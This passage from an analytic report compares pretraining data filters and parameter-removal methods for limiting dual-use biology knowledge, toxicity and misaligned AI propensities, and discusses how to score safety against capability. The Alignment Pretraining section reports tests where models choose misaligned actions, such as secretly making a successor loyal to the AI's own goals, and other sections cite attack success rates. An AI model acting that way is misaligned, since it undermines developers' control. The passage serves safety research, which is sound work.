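Another approach is to train on the target text but store what the model learns from it in parameters that the developer can later delete. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. In the Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology, the target topic.

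They treated three groups of articles differently:

- For articles labelled as biology, the model used all its parameters to make predictions, but training updated only the reserved ones.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parameters, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- For the remaining 90%, they trained the whole model in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

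This method can tolerate some labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to update them more than the rest of the model. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. A data filter using the same labels would have left all of them in the training data. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. That proportion fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

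Deleting parameters can also inflate the apparent safety gain. The damaged model may assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises its loss even if it still has much of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by training a simple adjustment to the model's output probabilities before measuring. A benchmark that compares filtering with parameter removal should include the same correction.

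In Shilov and colleagues' trade-off curves, selective gradient masking had a higher biology loss than either the weak or the strict filter at any given loss on other subjects. But these curves follow models through training, and a developer would deploy the finished models. Shilov and colleagues compared those by their compute penalty, the share of the baseline's compute that is effectively wasted. The table converts each penalty P into a slowdown of 1 ÷ (1 − P).

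| Method | Biology (target) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (adjacent) | Culture, geography and history (distant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 20 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Strict filter | 25 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| Selective gradient masking | 100 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

No method dominates another on all three measures. Selective gradient masking would dominate the strict filter if the comparison left out the distant subjects, and the strict filter would dominate the weak one if it left out the adjacent subjects.

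The filters appear to improve performance on distant subjects because the filtered models train on more text about them in the same number of steps. The weak filter's slowdown of 1.08 on adjacent subjects is more informative, because that model lost only articles labelled as biology and trained more on everything else, yet it still did worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Biology articles evidently help a model learn those subjects.

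The slowdown of 100 is the least certain entry. It comes from a penalty of 99%, and a penalty of 98.5% or 99.5% would change it to 67 or 200. It is also an extrapolation, because the baseline curve comes from models with 34 million to 254 million parameters, which span a factor of only about 56 in compute. The slowdown of 1.05 on distant subjects could be mostly noise, even after averaging over three runs.

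### Switching dual-use knowledge on and off

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes filtering as a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. In the work it summarises, Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic developed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They added a small removable module to each layer for each of four dual-use subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code (a stand-in for specialised software).

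When the model reads a virology paper, it uses its general parameters and the virology module to make predictions. Training on these papers always updates the module but updates the general parameters only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Deleting the module after training removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of capabilities.

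Roland and colleagues measured the result as a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of slowdown. A ratio of 0.5 means the model is as good as the baseline was halfway through training. They compared against checkpoints of one baseline run, whereas Rathi and Radford compared against finished models of different sizes. A large model stopped halfway can differ from a smaller one trained to the end, so slowdowns from the two methods may not be comparable.

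In an experiment on children's stories, deleting a GRAM module had almost the same effect as filtering. The average compute ratio on the removed topics was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering, and the ratios on the main collection of stories were 0.94 and 0.96. The slowdown on the removed topics was therefore only about 1.3×, probably because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from stories about other things.

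An 800-million-parameter model trained on real dual-use text also came close to filtering when every document had a label. When Roland and colleagues hid a random half of the labels, filtering left a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. But a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or disguised documents, and the researchers say the method still needs testing on such errors.

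### Who bears the capability cost

If everyone uses the same filtered model, a vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as any other user. A developer who stores that knowledge in removable parameters can instead give vetted users the full model and everyone else the restricted one. The two groups then lose different amounts of capability, so a report needs separate results for each.

The full version can be worse than an unfiltered model. In Shilov and colleagues' main experiment, it learned biology very inefficiently because most of its parameters couldn't learn from biology articles. The team also tried a relaxed setting that reserved more units for biology and let all the training text update some shared parameters. The table gives the biology slowdown for each group of users.

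| Approach | Vetted users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| One weakly filtered model | 20 | 20 |
| Selective gradient masking, main setting | 6.7 | 100 |
| Selective gradient masking, relaxed setting | 1.4 | 8.3 |

The relaxed setting restores almost all of the biology capability for vetted users but removes less of it from the restricted version than the filter does. Training one filtered and one unfiltered model would avoid this compromise but double the training cost. If the developer split the original budget between them, each model would get half the compute, which would affect its performance on every subject.

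Roland and colleagues report that GRAM outperformed filtering on the subjects each vetted user was allowed to keep. Part of the reason may be that they showed the model dual-use text three or four times as often as it occurs in the corpus and cut general text to compensate. I estimate from their token counts that this displaced about 2% of the general text, so the model was slightly worse for users with no interest in virology.

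Many legitimate users would still have the restricted version. A medical student or a small clinic may not pass the vetting, or may never apply. How much the full version helps therefore depends on the share of questions that vetted users ask. Suppose the restricted version loses 5 points on benign biology questions and the full version loses 0.5. If vetted users ask 2% of those questions, the average loss is 4.9 points, barely better than with the restricted version alone. If they ask 60%, it is 2.3 points.

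The safety gain also applies only to the restricted version. Anyone who steals the full version or misuses vetted access gets the dual-use knowledge, so a developer should report how capable the full version is and who can use it. Before releasing open weights, the developer would have to delete the modules, and vetted users would need separate access to the full version.

Some knowledge may not separate cleanly by any of these methods. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate, and says it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model. Training may affect how entangled these capabilities are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) trained six models, using selective gradient masking for anywhere from none to all of the training steps, and found that specialising some parameters in biology also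 made biology easier to separate from other subjects. If that holds for larger models, the capability lost by removing a subject will depend partly on how the developer trained the model beforehand.

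## Filtering toxic or misaligned text

The filters discussed so far remove text to stop a model from learning certain facts. Developers also filter text to make a model safer by changing its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. They might remove insults and slurs so that the model writes less abuse, or stories about treacherous AI systems so that it is less likely to imitate them.

### Knowledge and propensities

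A model's knowledge often depends on particular documents, such as those that explain what T4 DNA ligase does, while its propensities depend less on any one source. For example, a model can insult someone using ordinary words, and it can comply with a harmful request because it has learned to follow requests in general.

Post-training also changes a model's behavior more easily than it adds knowledge. In this stage, which follows pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by teaching it to be polite and to refuse harmful requests. A modest number of examples can change how a model behaves, but they won't teach it a field of science it has never read about.

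A filter aimed at propensities may have a differently shaped trade-off from one aimed at knowledge. A stricter biothreat filter should leave the model knowing less about biothreats both before and after post-training, and the capability lost is mainly in related science. Removing toxic text, however, also removes examples that help a model recognise toxicity. If post-training relies on that recognition, a stricter filter could make the pretrained model less toxic but the finished assistant more toxic.

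### Toxicity filters in 2023

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured part of this trade-off in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and removed documents that scored above a threshold.

To measure toxic generation, the researchers gave the pretrained models prompts and counted how often the continuations were toxic. They also fine-tuned the models to identify toxic text and to answer questions. The table shows percentage changes relative to the unfiltered model.

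| Threshold | Data kept | Toxic generation | Identifying toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

At thresholds of 0.9 and below, each percent of data removed reduced toxic generation by about 1.3–1.8%. In the Spanish stories experiment, by contrast, most of the effect came from removing the last few percent of the target text.

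The reduction in toxicity may be overstated, because the Perspective API both filtered the training data and scored the models' output. Any kind of abuse it does not detect would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the output.

Filtering out toxic text weakens a model's ability to identify toxicity more on difficult examples than on average. Longpre and colleagues measured how reliably a model ranks toxic text above harmless text, where guessing scores 50%. With the strictest filter, the score on Toxigen, a set of statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. On the last round of DynaHate, a collection of adversarial examples of hate speech, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, a loss of a quarter of the model's above-chance performance, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

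The drop in question answering may partly reflect the smaller amount of training data, but the kind of text removed also matters, since a quality filter that kept only 73% of C4 improved question answering by 1.2%. Documents that scored high for toxicity also tended to score higher for quality, which suggests the toxicity filter removed some useful writing. With one training run per setting, differences of a percent or two could be noise.

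The quality filters raised toxic generation by 7–11%. A developer who adds a quality filter and a toxicity filter together could therefore underestimate the safety gain from the toxicity filter, unless the baseline uses the same quality filter.

Longpre and colleagues also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of data with the lowest toxicity scores. It raised toxic generation by 15.6%, but improved toxicity identification by 1.4% and question answering by 1.7%. They advised developers to prioritise identification during pretraining and reduce toxic output later. They didn't test whether toxic output would also be easier to reduce in the models that identified toxicity better.

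### How post-training can reverse the safety gain

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the creators of WMDP, later tested this directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models with different seeds at each level. The models with no 4chan text represent the result of a perfect filter.

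They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers where one is preferred. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity on Toxigen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

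| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Leaving out the 4chan text makes the model 8.1 points less toxic before post-training, but 11.4 points more toxic after DPO. A developer who tested only the pretrained models would therefore choose a filter that makes the final assistant more toxic.

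The trade-off after DPO also changes direction as the toxic share grows. The next table adds results from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. It also includes prediction loss on ordinary web text as the measure of capability. Lower is better in every column except the first.

| 4chan share | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
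| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

The 5% model dominates the fully clean one, and the 10% and 15% models both dominate the 20% one, so the frontier lies in the middle of the range. Removing some of the toxic text helps, but removing all of it makes the assistant worse on both toxicity tests. The models differ much more in toxicity than in prediction loss, where the differences are small enough to be noise.

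Li and colleagues think a model trained on too little toxic text represents toxicity poorly. A network has to store more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so a rare concept may share a direction with unrelated ones, and suppressing it then disrupts them too. In a toy experiment, they trained tiny networks on sequences from three artificial sources and made one source rare. The rare source's representation overlapped more with those of the other sources, and the overlap shrank as they added more data from the rare source.

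They found some evidence of the same effect in the language models. Simple classifiers using the activity of individual attention heads were slightly better at detecting toxic text in the model trained with 25% 4chan data. The average improvement was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, and the model had more highly accurate heads that they could use for steering.

The comparison of steering methods again depends on the safety test. On Toxigen, weak steering of the 10% model dominates strong steering of the clean model, with toxicity of 16.3 against 19.8 and loss of 2.65 against 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, neither dominates, because the clean model is less toxic, at 13.3 against 20.1, but still has higher loss.

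They also attacked the models with 200 automatically optimised prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the one trained with toxic data. If we treat the results as independent, the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so this is only weak evidence that toxic data helps against attacks.

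Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more 4chan text trained on more tokens, up to 25.7 billion compared with 20.1 billion. The training recipe was therefore not fixed, and the extra tokens may have helped the unfiltered models slightly. A 4chan archive also contains a much higher concentration of abuse than ordinary web pages, so the best share of toxic text in this experiment is a poor guide to the best threshold for a real filter.

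### Replacing harmful text instead of only removing it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Safety Pretraining* with a filter for several kinds of harmful text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. All the models then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

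Finally, they fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems. This data is harmless, but training on it can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards, alongside average accuracy on nine capability tests.

| Pretraining text | Attack success | Average capability |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
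| Text scored 0 plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same plus refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The unfiltered model dominates the filtered one on these figures. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. When they rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the risks and context, the resulting model dominated the unfiltered one. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered attack success to 25.1%, and adding educational text about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

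The filter also removed some harmless text. To catch as much unsafe text as possible, Maini and colleagues gave each page the higher of two classifiers' scores, which also produced more false alarms. Some of the damage may come from these mistakes rather than from the absence of harmful examples.

The capability average is weak evidence that the filter did no damage. The unfiltered model scored 27.4% on MMLU and 18.8% on CommonsenseQA, both close to chance. Mathematics accuracy was only 7.0% before filtering and 5.7% after. None of the nine tests measured whether the models could recognise harmful text.

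Safety varied greatly by training stage. Without instruction training, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against a standard model and 11% of the time against one trained with the full set of safety methods, including tags that marked harmful passages. After instruction training, both rates were low. After the mathematics fine-tuning, they were 38.8% for the standard model and 8.4% for the best version of the safety-trained model. Measuring safety only after instruction training would have missed most of the difference between the models.

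In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues independently tested models from *Safety Pretraining*. The models had similar general capability, but their robustness was uneven. The improvement Maini and colleagues measured may therefore depend on the attack, so a single attack success rate is a weak basis for placing a model on a frontier.

### A conjecture about what filtering can change

O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works for harmful behavior that requires precise knowledge, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Their biothreat filters lowered accuracy on tests of the target knowledge to near chance, while filtering alone made the models in *Safety Pretraining* easier to attack. Li and colleagues' results also fit the conjecture, because removing toxic text made the finished assistants more toxic.

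But filtering can change a propensity before post-training. In the 2023 experiments, the strictest toxicity filter halved toxic generation. Removing toxic text can also remove knowledge, such as how to recognise abuse, and so affect a propensity that depends on it. Text about AI systems may have a similar role, because a model learns from it how an AI assistant is likely to behave.

### Removing and adding text about AI misbehavior

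Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their baseline included the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. Their filter removed general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the annealing data, and they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the token count the same.

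They also added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the training tokens, to the unfiltered corpus. These documents described AI systems that behaved either well or badly. To measure misalignment, they wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of a language model and asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

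The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles, but not those based on textbooks. The table gives misaligned choices before post-training and average capability after it, both in percent.

| Training text | Misaligned, article scenarios | Misaligned, textbook scenarios | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 49 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 | 48 |
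| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | – |
| Examples of aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 45 |

The filter lowered misalignment on both sets, which is evidence against the strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture. Adding examples of good behavior was more effective. The textbook results suggest that the models did more than memorize answers to the article scenarios.

A model that guessed would have a misalignment rate of about 50%. So would a model that always picked the first option, because Tice and colleagues presented the choices in both orders. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model became less able to tell the choices apart, rather than more inclined to misbehave. Guessing is less likely to explain the low rates after filtering or after adding good examples.

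The filter removed general discussion of AI along with the unfavourable portrayals, so the comparison can't show which removal lowered the misalignment rate. A developer who wants to keep useful text about AI would need to test the two removals separately.

Post-training reduced many of the differences. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the unfiltered assistant chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. The assistant trained on examples of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, although it had been more misaligned before post-training. This resembles the reversal with toxic text, but adding the bad examples only late in training could cause a lasting increase in misalignment.

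### The measured capability cost

Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the average score on seven capability tests by about 1.4 points, calculated from the individual scores. Half of the loss came from a test of spelling and other character-level tasks, which fell from 33% to 28%. Such tasks have little to do with AI, so chance or the repeated training text may explain the drop. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training with several random seeds, which would have helped show how much scores vary by chance.

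None of the seven tests focused on knowledge of AI, the field closest to the removed text. Questions about machine learning, computer science and AI safety would better test whether filtering caused unintended losses. The researchers say their filter preserved basic knowledge of AI, but the average score can't confirm it.

Adding good examples throughout training reduced measured capability more. Tice and colleagues report a drop of at most 4 points, based on rounded averages, but the individual scores imply about 4.6. Accuracy fell by 11 points on both PIQA and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The drop on PIQA is more than two-thirds of the baseline's above-chance accuracy.

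They also tried adding the examples only at the end of training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained with examples throughout. Its average capability was 47% rather than 45%, so neither model dominates the other. But a developer who cares most about factual knowledge might prefer the model trained with examples throughout, because the end-only model scored 47% on MMLU, which was 4 points lower and 6 points below the baseline.

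### Choosing the stage and the recognition tasks

Together, these experiments support a weaker form of the conjecture. Filtering can change a pretrained model's propensities, but later training may reduce or reverse the change. A frontier for such a filter should therefore report safety at the stage where people will use the model, which for an assistant is after post-training. If the developer also releases the pretrained weights, the pretrained model needs a separate frontier. If users can fine-tune the model, the developer should measure safety again after harmless fine-tuning.

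Capability should be measured at the same training stage as safety. Plotting the fall in misalignment from 45% to 9% against the capability scores in *Alignment Pretraining* would put pretrained models on one axis and assistants on the other. The experimenter also needs to give every model the same post-training and describe it, because the filter's safety gain can depend on it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the gain was −1.7 points after supervised fine-tuning and −11.4 after DPO.

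A model trained on toxicity-filtered data should be tested on recognising abuse, including implicit and deliberately difficult examples, with a separate score for each set. It should also be tested on telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Maini and colleagues tried 300 such harmless requests and found that their full method did not increase refusals. Rathi and Radford's document filter, however, did increase refusals of harmless requests.

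For a filter that removes text about misaligned AI, the corresponding task is to recognize deception, sabotage or attempts to avoid oversight in a record of an AI system's actions. Testing whether a model chooses aligned actions in scenarios doesn't measure this ability, because a model may choose well without being able to identify bad behavior in another system. A developer who plans to use the filtered model as a monitor would need to know whether filtering has weakened this ability.

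The result also depends on how much help the model gets with the recognition task. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled examples, while Li and colleagues put four examples in the prompt. A model might regain its ability to recognise abuse with fine-tuning but not from a prompt alone, so the developer should test it the way moderators or monitors would use it.

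## One combined score or a published frontier

A frontier rules out dominated filters but doesn't rank the others. A combined score ranks every filter, but someone first has to choose how many points of safety gain one point of capability is worth. If that exchange rate is 2, a filter that loses one more point of capability than another must add more than two extra points of safety gain to score higher.

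### The case for one score

Supporters of a single score can argue that a developer has to choose one filter for a model, and a frontier of thirty filters gives little help in choosing it. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022), which is about search systems, describes three ways to rank entries on both accuracy and cost. A benchmark can set a cost limit and rank the remaining systems by accuracy, set a minimum accuracy and rank the remaining systems by cost, or combine everything into one weighted score, which is the only method of the three that ranks every system.

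The best reply is that benchmark organisers don't have to rank the candidates. They can leave that to the developer, who has to make the decision and knows more about its users. Some comparisons don't need an exchange rate between safety and capability. Rathi and Radford could conclude that token filtering was better than document filtering because its curve dominated.

Another argument for a combined score is that most readers want a default ranking. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynaboard*, which describes a platform for ranking language models, that a leaderboard should offer a default ranking and let users change it. But people quote the default, so a developer whose filter comes first will advertise it as the best, even if a small change in the weights would put it third.

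Finally, critics can challenge a weight that they can see. Anyone who picks a filter from a frontier also applies an exchange rate, even if they don't state it. In the invented example from earlier, filter D gains 6 more points of safety than filter B and loses 3.5 more points in biology. A developer who picks D therefore values a point of biology at no more than about 1.7 points of safety gain. This is a good reason to make the exchange rate public, but the developer can publish the rate their choice implies alongside the frontier, without a combined score.

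### The case for a frontier

The same capability loss matters more to some users than to others. A gene-therapy company might reject a filter that lowers virology scores by five points, while a company that sells history lessons wouldn't notice. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) use economic theory to argue that no ranking of models can satisfy everyone. They recommend that leaderboards publish the statistics people care about, so that users can set their own weights and exclude models that don't meet their needs.

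One argument for a combined score is that people with similar jobs often agree on how to weight its parts. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest a separate ranking for each type of user, with weights estimated by asking people what they would pay for an improvement or by observing which models they use. This could work for the capability cost, but it would work badly for the safety gain because a survey of the model's customers would leave out most of the people a biological weapon could harm.

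Averages can also hide damage in adjacent subjects, and this affects both combined scores, which often include an average, and frontiers that use average MMLU accuracy as an axis. A combined score could reflect the damage by giving benign biology a heavy weight, so the choice of tests matters more here than the choice between a score and a frontier. Still, a frontier with a separate biology axis has the advantage of showing readers how large the biology loss is.

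The third argument is that developers can tune a combined score. A developer who knows the formula can pick the threshold that maximises the score, and one who chooses the weights after seeing the results can often make a preferred option win. In the invented example, A wins at exchange rates between 8 and 12, B between 1.7 and 8, and D below 1.7. Fixing the weights before training prevents the second kind of tuning. The tests used for a frontier should also be fixed before training.

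### Weighted sums

The simplest combined score subtracts the capability cost, multiplied by the exchange rate λ, from the safety gain:

score = safety gain − λ × capability cost

If λ is positive, the winner is always on the frontier. But some filters on the frontier can't win at any value of λ.

Suppose the invented example also includes filter E, with a safety gain of 15 points and a biology cost of 3.0. No other filter dominates it, since B (14 points of gain at a cost of 1.5) has a smaller gain and D (20 points at a cost of 5.0) has a higher cost. E beats B only if λ is below (15 − 14) ÷ (3.0 − 1.5), or 0.67. It beats D only if λ is above (20 − 15) ÷ (5.0 − 3.0), or 2.5, so no value of λ lets E beat both.

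On a graph, E lies below the straight line from B to D. A filter in such a dent in the frontier never gets the best combined score, however finely the developer varies λ.

Filter E could still be the right choice for a developer who needs a gain of at least 15 points and can't accept a loss of more than 4, because none of the other filters meets both requirements.

Teams would also have no reason to build filters like E for a weighted leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe a similar problem with accuracy rankings. If simple models reach about 80% accuracy and the leader reaches 92%, a small, cheap model with 85% gets little credit, although many people might want it.

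### The exchange rate in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tested every combination of two filters, the blocklist alone and the blocklist followed by the classifier, at the two stages of training. The table gives points lost relative to the unfiltered model. The safety gain is the fall in average accuracy on a multiple-choice and a cloze version of WMDP-Bio. The last column gives the average loss on MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, where a negative number means the filtered model did better.

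| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Safety gain | MMLU cost | Four-test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 9.76 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 9.28 | 0.10 | −1.83 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 9.16 | 1.01 | −1.32 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 8.69 | 1.76 | −0.17 |

With MMLU as the capability measure, the mixed filter in the second row dominates the two below it. It doesn't dominate the all-blocklist filter in the first row, which gains 0.48 more points of safety but loses 1.61 more points of MMLU. The all-blocklist filter is better only if a point of MMLU is worth less than about 0.30 points of safety gain (0.48 ÷ 1.61).

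A developer who thinks that one MMLU point is worth at least a third of a WMDP-Bio point should therefore choose the mixed filter. But the break-even rate depends heavily on how O'Brien and colleagues measured safety:

| Safety measure | Extra gain from the all-blocklist filter | Break-even exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze questions | 2.33 | 1.45 |
| Average of the two | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice questions | −1.38 | None, because the mixed filter dominates |

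Compared with the model trained with the mixed filter, the model trained with the all-blocklist filter answered about 25 fewer of the 1,076 cloze questions correctly, but about 12 more of the 868 multiple-choice questions. These differences partly cancel, leaving the 0.48-point advantage.

Such a small difference could easily be noise. If paired differences are about as noisy as single scores, as Wang found, the standard error from question sampling is roughly 1 point. If we treat the MMLU difference as exact, the 95% interval for the break-even rate runs from below zero to about 1.6. Variation between training runs would widen the interval.

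Some of the 1.61-point difference in MMLU may also come from the mixed filter's replacement text, which the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared. A developer couldn't use that text with the all-blocklist filter, which removes everything the blocklist flags.

### Ratios of gain to cost

Dividing the safety gain by the capability cost favours the mildest filter, although it seems to avoid choosing an exchange rate. In the invented example, the ratios are 12 for A, 9.3 for B, 4.8 for C and 4 for D. A filter with a safety gain of half a point and a capability cost of 0.02 would score 25, higher than all four, while removing almost no hazardous knowledge.

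Ratios also become unstable when the capability cost is close to zero. The mixed filter in *Deep Ignorance* has a ratio of 9.28 ÷ 0.10, or 93. Another 14 wrong answers on MMLU's 14,042 questions would have raised the cost to 0.20 and lowered the ratio to 46. The unfiltered model has no ratio, because both its gain and its cost are zero.

Negative costs are a bigger problem for the ratio. With the four-test average as the cost, the ratios from top to bottom of the table are 19, −5, −7 and −51. Ranking the filters from highest to lowest ratio would put the all-blocklist filter first, although it is the only one that reduced capability. Reversing the order would put the last filter first, although the mixed filter has a larger safety gain and a larger improvement in capability. When the cost is negative, a larger capability improvement moves the ratio towards zero and a larger safety gain moves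 it away from zero.

A ratio is more useful for comparing two neighbouring points on the frontier. Dividing the extra gain by the extra capability cost gives the exchange rate at which the two points are equally good, and readers can compare that rate with their own. The ratio still needs an error bar, especially when the two costs are close.

### Safety gain with a capability floor

A developer can instead set the largest acceptable capability loss and rank the filters that stay within it by safety gain. With a limit of 4 points in biology, this method selects filter E, which no weighted sum can select. The developer can also set a separate limit for each subject, such as 2 points in biology and 1 in law, without deciding how many points of law a point of biology is worth.

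The filter selected depends on the limit set on capability loss. In *Deep Ignorance*, a limit of 1 MMLU point selects the mixed filter and a limit of 2 selects the all-blocklist filter. Any loss within the limit is ignored, so the second choice gives up 1.61 points of MMLU for 0.48 points of safety gain. A limit can also exclude a filter over a tiny difference. The filter that used the classifier at both stages lost 1.01 points, so it would fail the 1-point limit by 0.01.

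A non-inferiority test against the same limit changes the result again. With one run of each model and the noise levels assumed earlier for the full MMLU test, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 1.35 points above the measured loss. That puts the upper end at 3.1 points for the all-blocklist filter and 1.5 for the mixed one, so only the mixed filter passes a 2-point limit. None of the four passes a 1-point limit.

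A developer with a firm safety requirement can reverse the method by setting a minimum safety gain and choosing the filter with the smallest capability loss. In both versions, filters that miss the limit are unranked. Publishing the chosen filter for each of several limits shows readers how much the choice depends on the limit.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is a single score for a whole set of filters, such as one classifier at several thresholds. On a graph of safety gain against capability loss, each filter is one corner of a rectangle of worse results, and the opposite corner is a reference point that the experimenter chooses. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once, or the total volume if there are three measures.

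This example uses filters A, B and D, with the reference point at zero safety gain and a cost of 6 points. Between costs of 0.5 and 1.5, the best available gain is 6, which gives an area of 6. Between 1.5 and 5.0 it is 14, which adds 49. Between 5.0 and 6.0 it is 20, which adds 20, for a total of 75. Filter C adds nothing because B dominates it, but E would still add 2 even though it sits in a dent in the frontier.

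The choice of reference point can decide who wins. Suppose one developer offers only filter B and another offers only filter D:

| Reference cost | Hypervolume of B | Hypervolume of D |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 63 | 20 |
| 10 points | 119 | 100 |
| 25 points | 329 | 400 |

B wins if the reference capability loss is below about 13 points, and D wins if it is higher. One possible reference is 25 points, the loss that would reduce a baseline scoring 50% on a four-choice test to guessing. This choice gives D a lot of credit for being better than models no developer would release.

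Hypervolume also rewards developers for submitting more filters. An extra filter or a lucky measurement can increase the area but never reduce it. A benchmark that compares classifiers this way should allow each developer the same number of training runs.

### Scores that researchers have used

Training corpora are commonly benchmarked by training a model on each one with a fixed recipe and ranking them by the model's average score on a core set of tasks. This shows which corpus produces the better general model. But the average doesn't measure safety, and a filter that removed all virology text would barely change it.

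Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used a weighted score that covers both sides. They compared eight methods of removing hazardous biology knowledge from a finished 8-billion-parameter model:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in utility) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − chance)

On Che and colleagues' combined score, the original model scores 0, and a method that reduces WMDP-Bio accuracy to chance without affecting utility scores 1. Utility is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, which are mostly multiple-choice. Che and colleagues gave MT-Bench more weight because it was the only one that measured fluency.

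One point of utility counts the same as one point of WMDP-Bio, so a point of MMLU counts for a quarter of a point. That weight is just below the break-even rate of 0.30 in *Deep Ignorance*. The formula would favour the all-blocklist filter if the other two utility tests showed no difference, but the mixed filter if MMLU were the only utility test.

The exchange rate also determines which method comes first in Che and colleagues' ranking. Representation rerouting scored 0.96 and a method called ELM scored 0.95. ELM reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy by 2 points more, but it also lost about 2.25 points more utility. ELM would come first if a point of utility were worth less than about 0.9 points of WMDP-Bio accuracy.

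The score doesn't show why a method did poorly. Gradient difference and TAR scored only 0.17 and 0.09. Both had reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy almost to chance, but the models could barely write fluently afterwards. Readers can see this because Che and colleagues published each test result beside the score.

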